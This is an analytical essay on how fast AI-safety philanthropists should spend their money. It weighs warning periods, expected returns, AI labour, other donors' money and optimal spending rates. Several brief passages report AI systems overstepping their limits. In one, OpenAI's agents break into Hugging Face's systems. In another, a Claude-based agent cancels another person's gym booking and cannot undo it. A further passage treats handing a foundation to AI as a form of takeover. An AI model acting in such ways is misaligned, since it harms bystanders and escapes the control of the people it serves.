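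Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar claim in a 2023 reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he expected the average gap to be smaller. Later researchers can study the systems that are actually dangerous, and more people take the danger seriously by then.

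If this applied to everything money can buy, it would be a very strong argument for saving. In the two-date example, the break-even chance of arrival within five years would rise from 29% to 93%, because each saved dollar would do ten times as much good. But that calculation assumes waiting five years brings the funder close to arrival, which it doesn't if the hazard is constant. To get the tenfold gain, the funder has to recognise the last years before arrival and find people able to use the money.

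The claim is therefore a better argument for training people now than for saving money. Suppose a grant can pay for one year of research today or train one new researcher. If the new researcher has a 50% chance of still being in the field during the last year before AI arrives, and a year's work is then worth ten times as much, the training is worth five years of today's research. It is the better choice unless AI has more than an 80% chance of arriving before the training ends. Somebody will also have to pay the researcher's salary in that last year, which is a reason to save some of the money.

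People disagree about whether human expertise will still matter by then. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, compares two possibilities. The first is that human and AI research add up. If AI contributes 100 units and humans contribute 10, one more unit of human research raises the total by less than 1%. The second is that people mainly direct AI researchers and judge their results, which makes the total closer to human understanding multiplied by AI effort. Increasing human understanding from 10 units to 11 would then raise the total by 10%.

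One reader replied that the need for expert supervisors wouldn't last long, and that methods for monitoring powerful AI would do more good because they would let people use it safely on every research problem. The reader also favoured early work on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual research, and on problems that people could prepare over a few years for AI to finish. Another reader found AI systems useful only on subjects he already almost understood, since otherwise he couldn't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one. If that remains true of more capable systems, a funder who expects AI to do most of the late research still has good reason to pay for human expertise now.

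## Whether money keeps its use once transformative AI is near

Most of the spending rates so far depend on the assumption that transformative AI sets a deadline, after which unspent money is worthless. Cook and Corlouer assume this in their nine main cases, as does Dickens in the rule he uses for his own donor-advised fund. If money stays useful for longer, a funder has less reason to hurry.

A hard deadline comes without notice, and any money still saved at that point is useless. With a warning period, funders have time to spend some of their savings first. In a transition, AI changes the world over months or years, and money can still affect the outcome while that happens.

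Some evidence suggests that AI systems can become very capable well before the world changes much. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #181*, an issue of his newsletter, that by one count 19 of the 24 predictions *AI 2027* made for 2026 had come true by August. But he thinks the practical effects have been smaller than one would have expected from systems this capable. A similar lag after AGI arrives would give funders time to act, unless the outcome depends on what the first few systems do.

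### What a warning is worth

Cook and Corlouer tested a warning period, which they call a fire alarm, in their main model. When the alarm sounds, the funder learns exactly how far away AGI is. If it sounds six months before AGI and the funder can spend 10% of the remaining capital, the value of the best schedule is 36% higher than with no warning. If it sounds a year before and the funder can spend 20%, the value is 56% higher. Starting with 50% more capital raises the value by only 22%.

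The six months is their guess at how far a less careful AI company would trail a leader that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety. Their 90% interval runs from one month to two years. They assumed the funder could spend only a small part of the capital because some assets are hard to sell, transactions take time, and the funder may suspect a false alarm.

On balance, Cook and Corlouer expected money spent this late to bring worse returns, so they cut the research exponent to 0.05 and the influence exponent from 0.2 to 0.1. People might panic and coordinate badly, and the most useful technical work might happen only inside secure facilities. AI companies might resist outside influence because more bad actors would be trying to sway them. Researchers who thought AGI was near might also care less about pay. On the other hand, people would know what AGI looked like, some would work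 harder or take safety more seriously, and the funder could carry out a plan prepared in advance.

In both runs, the best plan with a warning was to spend more in the early years than with no warning, even though a warning would seem to be a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer found this surprising and did not explain it. The low exponents are probably the reason. At an exponent of 0.05, a funder with a tenth as much money still gets 89% as much late research, and at 0.1 they get 79% as much influence. A small reserve therefore gets most of the benefit of a warning. Early work also makes late work more productive in the model, since doubling the stock of either research or influence before the alarm makes a given sum add 23% more afterwards.

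If late progress depended more on money, a warning could favour saving after all. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenth of the money would buy only half as much late research. This fits Cook and Corlouer's expectation that the warning lowered spending in their Monte Carlo simulation, which kept the ordinary exponents. The gains of 36% and 56% also deserve little weight because they depend on the units used to measure money, the flaw Trammell noticed.

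Real warnings are also less precise than the one in the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz called this "our clearest fire alarm yet", but no one could tell from it when transformative AI would arrive. A funder who spent a fifth of their capital in response might face another warning a year later with less money.

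### MacAskill's case for saving

William MacAskill thinks large donors should save most of their money to spend during an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. He argued this in July 2026 in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson about early-stage research.

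MacAskill starts by arguing that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect money to grow 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced in AI's potential impact. A reader of one reply to MacAskill doubted this, writing that if such returns were easy to earn at limited risk, anyone able to earn them should set up a competitor to the trading firm Jane Street. MacAskill's expected returns are also far above the 5% after inflation that Dickens usually assumes.

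MacAskill also expects money to become easier to spend. Organisations grow slowly today partly because they have to find and hire suitable people. If AI can do the staff's work, a funder could expand a successful project by paying for more computing power.

MacAskill's third premise is that prices will shift in the funder's favour. As intellectual work becomes abundant, its price falls relative to other things, and some institutions, such as the patent system, stop making sense. He expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions.

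Businesses are adopting AI at very different speeds. According to figures from the payments company Ramp, reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz, the 1% of American businesses that spent most on AI in July 2026 spent a median of $7,400 per employee, compared with $11.95 at the median firm. A foundation that used AI heavily might therefore be able to do things that most large organisations couldn't. But AI companies would probably adapt even faster, and could take many of the bargains first.

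MacAskill would use the saved money to direct AI researchers towards work that makes the transition safer, such as defences against biological weapons, information security, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He would also fund neglected theoretical fields such as population ethics. He is also concerned that only a small elite might have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice.

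MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving in the meantime. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as saying that current opportunities might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best grants today are often those that help a donor give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. The abstract of an earlier paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025), likewise argues that people can't always leave the challenges of that period to future AI systems.

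Manifund reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. If "budget" means all the money the donor plans to give, and the period starts in August 2026, these figures are about 1.5% and 9–15% of present capital a year. The difference may partly depend on fund size. $300 million a year is 1.5% of a $20 billion fund but 7.5% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed.

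### How well AI labour already replaces people

MacAskill's case depends on funders being able to buy large amounts of AI labour and trust it to do useful work. AI companies already rely on such labour to some extent. The host of 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time*, summarising research by Ajeya Cotra, said that all the leading developers are gradually converging on the same strategy of using each generation of AI to help align, understand and control the next.

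Evidence from theoretical safety research is more modest. John Wentworth works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Wentworth had found by August 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude was meaningfully speeding up his work, but only in the previous few months. This is one researcher's impression, and Claude was helping him rather than replacing him.

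In pure mathematics, AI can already do more by itself. Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a lower bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, from 41.6% to 67.2%.

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), an essay by James Tillman published by Forethought, suggests why money may buy progress more easily in some fields than in others. Some recent models keep improving at a task as they use more computing power on it, even far beyond the amount used per task in training, so a funder could get a better answer by paying for more computing power. But Tillman expects this to work best where small steps forward are easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity.

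Much safety research is hard to check, including arguments about how future AI systems will behave. Redwood Research, working with Anthropic, has built an index that tests how well models reason about conceptual questions like these. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it will be accurate for models that reason better than people, because the tasks depend on matching human judgement. A funder who bought this kind of research from AI would therefore still need experts to judge it.

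AI workers can also do things that nobody wanted. In 2026, a man in Australia used an agent based on Claude to book a gym class, then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list. The agent cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list and couldn't undo it. An agent handling grants could do much more harm by following instructions this way.

Funders may not always have access to the best systems either. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities, so it delayed the release and paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security rules. It began releasing the model about a month later. But if developers hold back their best systems for longer during an intelligence explosion, outside funders may be unable to buy the most useful AI labour at any price.

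AI may also learn to do research before it learns to run organisations. According to another Forethought essay, AI companies may initially lack data on most real-world jobs because they will have concentrated on teaching AI to improve AI. The essay predicts that AI will learn new jobs at least as efficiently as people do, since learning methods that work in one field usually transfer to others. Even so, the shortage of researchers could end before the shortage of people who can persuade officials or manage charities.

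### Whether anyone will still be in control

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible. He argues that money will do much less good later, because by then people will be dead, will already have lost, or will be in a world where things are going well. In that last case, he expects funding to be abundant and the best chances to change the outcome to have passed. He accepts that funders may hedge against different possible futures, but he objects to investing in AI to give more later, partly because this may speed up the development they worry about.

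How much an investment speeds up AI depends on whether the funder buys new or existing shares. The company gets the money from new shares and can spend it on computing power. Money for existing shares goes to another investor, and the company benefits only indirectly, through a higher share price.

Zvi Mowshowitz's argument doesn't cover the situation MacAskill's plan depends on, in which AI already does much of the world's research but the outcome for people is still undecided. Manifund doubts that people would have much control by then. MacAskill suggests that a donor could let "some aligned AI" run a foundation. Manifund objects that waiting for better AI and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

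The objection is strong against handing the whole foundation over to an AI system. A funder shouldn't let an AI system control the money unless it is trustworthy enough, and by the time one is, much of the alignment problem will already have been solved. But a funder could still pay for research by AI systems that nobody fully trusts, if people or other systems can check the results. MacAskill's plan therefore needs a period in which AI can replace most staff and people can still supervise it. Nobody knows whether there will be such a period, or how long it would last.

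The two sides also disagree about what is at stake. In a comment on the reply, Carol N, its author, explained that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. If so, aiming for the best of them could be worth far more than preventing extinction, and how to reach them may become clearer during the intelligence explosion. This makes waiting easier to defend, but a funder who mainly wants to prevent an AI takeover has less use for money that becomes available only after the first dangerous systems exist. Another reader noticed that MacAskill hardly discusses risk in the conversation.

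### Work that takes calendar time

MacAskill worries that his whole argument might also fail because giving away large sums well may require learning step by step from real-world experience, and perhaps no amount of AI thinking could speed this up.

Manifund thinks this is a serious problem. New organisations need time to work out what to do and to build trust among their staff and legitimacy with outsiders. Funders need time too, because they learn by making grants and seeing which ones work. Manifund doubts that donors can move quickly from giving small sums to huge ones, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of a donor who did.

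A July 2026 newsletter from the Financial Access Initiative raises a similar question about Warren Buffett's fortune of more than $150 billion, which is to go to his family's foundations, which have no experience with sums near that size. Neither example shows that rapid giving fails, but a funder who multiplied their money a hundredfold in a few years would face the same difficulty.

Some projects take years for physical reasons. A reader of Manifund's reply mentioned growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. He thinks this work should be finished well before AGI, because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches.

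Elections have fixed dates, so a funder who thinks it matters who governs the United States during an intelligence explosion can't hold their money until the explosion begins. Manifund expected spending to reach $20 billion on the 2026 American election, and probably a lot more on the 2028 one. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, a proposal it would benefit from.

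The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the percentages, because MacAskill also favours grants that build capacity for later. Manifund thinks most ordinary grants already do this, since they create organisations and give funders practice. If Manifund is right, MacAskill's own argument supports spending more than 5%.

### What a tenfold return does to the schedule

Much of MacAskill's argument depends on high returns alone, as the base case shows. If money grows tenfold in five years, the continuous return is 46% a year. That is above the 42% at which, under the formula, a funder with a six-year median, a 1% discount rate and a returns exponent of 0.3 should wait, even though the formula assumes that money is worthless after arrival.

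But such a return is unlikely to last. Suppose that money earns a high return, r₁, for five years and an ordinary return, r₂, of 7% a year afterwards. The best initial spending rate is then

x(0)/M = 1/[(e^(5a) − 1)/a + e^(5a)/b]

where a = (ηr₁ − h − d)/(1 − η) and b = (h + d − ηr₂)/(1 − η). For tenfold growth, a is 0.018 and b is 0.149, which gives a spending rate of 8%. The last column of the table shows how much of today's fund the best schedule sets aside for spending before the end of 2029.

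| Growth over the first five years | Initial spending rate | Share of today's fund set aside for use by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% a year | 15% | 40% |
| Tenfold | 8% | 28% |
| Hundredfold | 3.5% | 18% |

With ordinary returns, the share is in the middle of Manifund's 30–50% range, and even hundredfold growth doesn't bring it down to 5%. High returns are a good reason to spend more slowly, but a funder who believes in a hard deadline needs another reason to save as much as MacAskill's draft suggested.

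The table also assumes that the money grows equally fast whether or not AI arrives. But shares in AI companies would probably rise most if AI arrived soon, and those gains would be of little use if it were then too late to act.

Suppose a funder makes one grant today and another in five years. If the median time until transformative AI is six years, there is a 44% chance that it arrives between the two grants. The next table shows the best share of the money to give today, ignoring other catastrophes. In the last row, the average gain is also about tenfold, but most of that gain comes in cases where AI arrives.

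| What savings become after five years | Savings useless after arrival | Savings half as useful after arrival | Savings as useful as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as large | 66% | 55% | 46% |
| 10 times as large | 46% | 35% | 27% |
| 20 times if AI arrives, twice if it doesn't | 63% | 43% | 31% |

If money is useless after transformative AI arrives, tenfold growth lowers the share to give today from 66% to 46%. But if most of the gain comes with AI's arrival, the share returns to 63%, so a large average gain makes almost no difference. If money stays fully useful, the timing of the gains hardly matters, because the funder can still use gains that come with AI's arrival.

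None of these shares is close to 5%. At an exponent of 0.3, a share that low would be justified only if savings could later buy about a thousand times as much as they do today. This could happen if savings grew a hundredfold and prices fell to a tenth of what they are now.

A higher exponent makes saving nearly everything much easier to justify. With tenfold growth and money that stays fully useful, the best share to give today is 27% at an exponent of 0.3, 9% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.6. MacAskill's case therefore depends heavily on his claim about AI labour. Saving nearly everything makes sense if returns diminish slowly because a funder can buy almost any number of capable AI workers, but not if good projects remain scarce.

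The length of the transition matters for the same reason. At an exponent of 0.3, a sum spent over six months achieves a fifth as much as the same sum spent over five years. If a fund grew tenfold but had to be spent in six months, it would achieve about 40% as much as the original fund would over five years. At an exponent of 0.6, it would achieve about 60% more than the original fund.

### Value drift and smaller donors

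The risk of value drift grows the longer donors wait. Forethought lists this risk among the objections that MacAskill and Davidson discussed. If the chance of drift is 13% a year, there is a 50% chance that the money will still go to its original purpose after five years. If what the money achieves scales with the amount spent to the power of 0.3, a tenfold return only doubles it, and the risk of drift cancels out that gain.

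One remedy they discussed is for donors to irrevocably hand control of their money to independent foundations bound by a constitution, but trustees can also drift from the original purpose. A strict constitution written in 2026 might prevent a foundation from making the unexpected grants that MacAskill hopes will be bargains, while a looser one would protect that purpose less well.

MacAskill has other doubts about saving. Very large spending might attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might offer worse opportunities for philanthropy. New donors might also fund the best projects first.

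He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small gift can go to a good project that is ready to use it, while a fund of several billion dollars would soon run out of such projects. In a May 2026 post that the EA Forum Podcast recorded, a donor who had left a large technology company for a non-profit reported giving less than before in absolute terms but a larger share of their income. The donor called the present "a key window of opportunity" because they thought transformative AI was coming very quickly.

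## What other funders' money does to the best timing

Most of the spending rates given so far assume a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. A real donor controls only a small part of it, so they should compare how much good one more dollar would do this year with how much it would do in a later year. Because returns diminish, a dollar usually does less good in a year when other people give a lot.

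### The value of one more dollar

Suppose a year's progress is proportional to everyone's combined spending raised to the power of η. If η is 0.3, an extra dollar does 38% less good in a year when combined spending is twice as high, and 80% less when it is ten times as high.

In the two-date example, saved money grows by 40% in five years. If combined spending grows by more than 62% in that time (about 10% a year), a small donor does more good by giving today, even if AI is certain not to arrive during those five years.

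With a constant hazard, a small donor should save only if combined spending will grow more slowly than (r − h − d)/(1 − η) a year. Base-case spending grows at exactly this rate, so if all funders together followed the base-case schedule, it wouldn't matter when a small donor gave. With a six-year median, base-case spending falls by 8% a year, so a small donor who accepts that median should give now unless they expect combined spending to fall faster. With a 24-year median, they should give now if they expect combined spending to grow by more than 4% a year.

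The forum post *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* defines patience as thinking that the community's current spending rate is too high. A large foundation can keep most of its capital for later years without being patient in this sense, if it thinks that funders as a whole should spend more now.

Savings are most useful if other funders leave. Trammell, who helped develop a fund that invests donations for later use, said it would do the most good after a sharp rise in need or a fall in funding (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). A year later, the collapse of FTX caused such a fall in funding for AI safety.

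### Patient and impatient funders

Large funders must also consider how others will respond to their plans. Trammell analyses two funders who pay for the same good and differ only in their discount rates. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder pays for everything later. Even a slight difference in patience produces this division, because whenever both are giving, the patient funder would rather save some of their money for later.

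Trammell finds that the same logic applies to preventing human extinction, even though one might expect the patient funder to pay for that first. A patient funder may prefer to invest the money and do more prevention later if the risk will still be there.

Trammell's model has no arrival hazard, but in the base case a constant hazard affects timing exactly as a discount rate does. The model can therefore also represent two funders who disagree about timelines. Suppose their median forecasts for AI's arrival are six and 24 years, and both have a 7% return, a 1% discount rate and an η of 0.3. If each were the only funder, the one with short timelines would spend 15% of their capital a year and the one with long timelines 2.6%.

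If the short-timeline funder ignores the other's plans, they will spend 15% of their own capital every year. The long-timeline funder thinks that only 2.6% of the two funders' joint capital should go out each year. They should give nothing as long as the other is already spending more than that, which is the case while

long-timeline funder's share of joint capital < 1 − 2.6/15

or about 83%. Their share rises while they wait, because their own capital grows and the other funder keeps spending.

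The short-timeline funder may instead count on the long-timeline funder to take over, and can then spend even faster, using up all their money before the other begins. The table shows how long the long-timeline funder should wait in each case.

| Long-timeline funder's share of the money today | Wait if the other funder ignores their plans | Wait if the other funder counts on them |
|---|---|---|
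| 90% | none | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 25 years | 20 years |
| 1% | 41 years | 36 years |

The impatient funder gains by counting on the other to pay for the later years, but total spending then drops suddenly at the handover. Trammell shows that both funders could do better with a smoother schedule. They could keep to one without a contract if each can see the other's spending and would stop cooperating if the other broke the agreement.

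A 25-year wait is hard to take literally, because even the long-timeline funder thinks AI will more likely than not have arrived by then. That funder should also ask why a well-informed colleague expects AI so much sooner, and perhaps shorten their own timeline, which would shorten the wait.

If the two funders agree on a six-year median and differ only in patience, much less is at stake. If one has a discount rate of zero and the other has a rate of 1%, the more patient funder should wait only if they hold less than about 10% of the joint money. Even then, waiting raises the value of their money by only about 1% a year, so almost any practical reason to give now would outweigh that gain.

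American law also limits waiting by requiring charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell calculates that such a minimum can prevent almost all the good that a small, very patient funder could otherwise do. But that result holds only if the funder can wait a very long time, which is unlikely if transformative AI is near.

### One billion now or ten billion later

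Manifund argues against MacAskill's case for saving by pointing to other funders' money. Donors who expect transformative AI soon mostly have their wealth in AI companies, so if AI stocks rise tenfold, their money grows tenfold too. A donor who waits for the same gain will be richer but won't hold a larger share of these donors' combined money.

In Manifund's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding. If they wait until the money has grown to $10 billion, new donors who could now give $100 billion a year will be able to give $1 trillion. The first donor's share falls from 50% to 1%. If impact is proportional to share, as Manifund assumes, waiting is 50 times worse.

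Measuring impact by share exaggerates the loss. It implies that when everybody's money grows tenfold, a donor achieves no more than before, although the field can buy ten times as much. With an η of 0.3, waiting multiplies the donor's money by 10 and the value of each dollar by K^(−0.7), where K is the growth in combined spending:

| Growth in combined spending while the donor waits | Value of waiting relative to giving now, by share | Value of waiting relative to giving now, at an η of 0.3 |
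|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 27 times | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 500 times | 0.02 | 0.13 |

On Manifund's figures, combined spending grows 500-fold, from $2 billion to $1 trillion, which makes waiting about eight times worse than giving now. If combined spending grows only tenfold, waiting is twice as good as giving now. The two options break even if spending grows about 27-fold, before allowing for the risk that transformative AI arrives before the delayed money is spent.

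The conclusion therefore depends on how much new money arrives and how much of it goes to AI safety. A trillion dollars a year for AI safety is hard to imagine, but giving now becomes better than waiting at much lower levels of funding.

### Anthropic and OpenAI money

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. The debut valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a record. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. In March the same pledges had been worth about $38 billion, by the estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

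A month before the debut, Anthropic announced it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares are worth $75 billion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the company will own the fund outright, and that the fund can give to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic said it wouldn't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

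Anthropic's 5,300 employees may also become large donors. The company matches their gifts of shares, and for early employees it added three shares for every one they gave. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money can have reached charities yet.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the company. Olson puts the stake at about $130 billion. That values OpenAI at $500 billion, well below what investors were paying in 2026, so the stake is probably worth more. In October 2025, OpenAI said the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to technical work intended to make society more resilient to AI. Only the technical work overlaps much with AI safety.

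In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That figure covers every cause and is still far less than the $100 billion a year in Manifund's example. Donors may also give less than they intend. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

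### Giving before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics early, anticipated much of this in December 2025 in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or half each year. Giving the second $100,000 now would increase this year's funding by 9%, while holding it until next year would increase that year's funding by only 1%.

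To get his percentages, Kaufman treated impact as proportional to a donor's share, as Manifund does. At an η of 0.3, the $100,000 would still do about four and a half times as much good this year. He added that money would matter most now if it helped organisations prepare to use the larger sums well.

He said the argument could fail if Anthropic collapsed, if it didn't go public for a long time, or if its employees wanted to fund other things. At the time, people expected a valuation of $300 billion, and the median date on a forecasting market for the company to go public was June 2027. It went public seven months before that date at five times that valuation, so the first two risks are now much smaller. It is still unclear whether its employees will want to fund other things.

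Kaufman acted on his argument. He and his wife had given away half their income since 2014, but in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%, as he explains in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. He also gave more because he thought this was a critical time for preventing a disaster from very powerful AI, a reason unrelated to Anthropic's donors.

The argument is strongest in the months before the new donors start giving. A donor who waits until late 2027 may find the best projects already funded. But expected money can also fail to arrive. In 2022, charities that relied on FTX's foundation lost grants they had been promised. Kaufman told Transformer that donations from Anthropic employees would at least be less likely to be clawed back, because the employees had earned their shares legitimately.

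Suppose that next year's funding will either rise tenfold or, if AI companies crash and existing donors lose money too, fall by half. At an η of 0.3, an extra dollar next year would do a fifth as much good as one given today if funding rises, and 1.6 times as much if it falls. With a 7% return, giving now is better if the chance of a rise is above about 48%. A donor who thinks the chance is lower should save, preferably in something other than AI shares.

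### How much will go to AI safety

Small changes in the share of new money that goes to AI safety can change whether a donor should give now or later. Suppose AI safety funding is now $2 billion a year, as in Manifund's example, and $37 billion a year in new philanthropy starts next year. For a donor whose savings earn 7%, giving now is better if even 1% of the new money goes to AI safety.

For a donor who expects a tenfold return, the threshold is much higher. If the new donors' wealth also grows tenfold and the existing $2 billion stays level, giving now is better only if more than about 14% of the new money goes to AI safety. The share that will go to AI safety is probably the most important number in the dispute between Manifund and MacAskill about other funders, and nobody knows what it will be.

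There is reason to expect a substantial share, because many Anthropic employees think AI is dangerous and several organisations that advise donors on AI safety are ready to help them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said the organisation wants to spend faster in response to the new wealth.

But the donors have many other interests. Effective altruists have long supported global health and animal welfare, and in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Anthropic has said the Public Benefit Fund might address the effects of AI on jobs. It also says its AI safety research will continue inside the company, so the fund may pay for very little safety research.

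Donors may also avoid organisations that criticise the companies that made them rich. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much of the money. For independent evaluators, donations could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the kind of organisation that might do the reviewing.

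A donor should therefore estimate future funding separately for each kind of work. Technical research that Anthropic's employees admire may soon have plenty of money, so a gift to it does more good now than later. Work that depends on independence from AI companies may get little new money, so the share argument is no reason to rush gifts to it. The same may be true of political work, since the Public Benefit Fund can't pay for it. American law also limits how much one person can give directly to a candidate, so a few very rich donors can't fully replace many smaller ones.

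### Research that would happen anyway

AI companies, universities and governments also do safety research that no philanthropist pays for. Cook and Corlouer leave most of this research out of their model. They expect this omission to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for funders with long timelines, because others will have done more research if AI arrives later.

They suggest several corrections besides raising the discount rate. One lets the research stock grow by itself in proportion to its size, but this soon produces runaway growth. A more realistic one adds a separate term for the research others do each year.

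How outside research affects timing depends on the success curve. If the chance of success were proportional to the research stock, as in the base case, outside research would raise that chance without changing what the funder's own research adds, so the best schedule would stay the same. With an S-shaped curve, outside research changes when the funder can make the most difference.

Suppose the chance of success is 10% today, the steepness is 0.15, and others add 2 units of preparedness every year:

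| AI arrives | Chance of success without the funder | Gain from one extra unit of preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 1.4 points |
| In 5 years | 33% | 3.4 points |
| In 10 years | 69% | 3.1 points |
| In 15 years | 91% | 1.2 points |
| In 20 years | 98% | 0.3 points |

The faster others work, the sooner the funder should spend. When others work quickly, the funder makes the most difference if AI arrives in five to ten years and almost none if it arrives in 20, because others will probably have solved the problem by then. Saving for distant dates is therefore a mistake. But if others add only half a unit a year, they take about 29 years to reach the steepest part of the curve, and their research becomes a reason to save.

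Cook and Corlouer also suggest treating the funder's research as speeding up progress that would happen anyway. Suppose an AI company will develop a particular safety method in five years, whatever the funder does. A grant that produces the method today helps only if AI arrives within those five years. With a median arrival time of 24 years, the chance of that is 13%, so the grant is worth only 13% as much as if nobody else would ever do the work.

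This kind of grant also loses more value when it is delayed. If the funder waits a year, the method arrives four years ahead of the company's version instead of five, and the grant loses about 21% of its value, compared with only 3% for research that nobody else will do. If a company is likely to do the work soon, a funder should pay for it at once or leave it to the company.

Cook and Corlouer point out that the model needs no correction if others do little research, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if others do a lot. They suggest that the funder's real challenge may be to persuade the rest of the world to do a lot of research.

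### How much society should spend

The economist Jones (2025) estimates the right level of spending in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of average income. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

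Jones's baseline has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones then varied the inputs at random in 10 million simulations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. These results give no weight to future generations.

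However, the baseline figure seems to contain a mistake. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of income. By Jones's figures, removing all the removable risk is worth only about 0.6 years of income. The model appears to count the benefit in years of income but include the cost of only one of the ten years of spending.

If all ten years are counted and the other baseline inputs stay the same, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero. It rises to 1% of GDP at a risk of about 2.6%, and to 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year therefore still holds for people who accept those estimates, but not for people who think the risk is 1%.

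Jones estimates how much to spend, not when. In his model, the risk comes once, at a known date, and society spends the same share of GDP every year until then. He finds that society should spend a higher share each year if the risk is five years away than if it is 20. But because the share is the same every year, the model can't compare spending early with spending late. It also doesn't let society save money and earn interest on it.

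If society should spend 1% of GDP on AI safety and spends far less, more spending would be worth its cost. But that might be just as true in ten years, so a private funder deciding whether to spend now also needs to know whether governments will raise their spending toward that level.

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI work in 2026. If η is 0.3 and combined spending rose 300-fold, an extra private dollar would do about a fiftieth as much good as it does today. A funder who expects governments to spend on that scale should spend their own money before governments do, and consider using some of it to make governments act sooner. Bringing a $290 billion programme forward by one day would add about $800 million of spending. If governments never catch up, their underspending makes private money more valuable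 at every date but gives the funder no reason to prefer one date to another.
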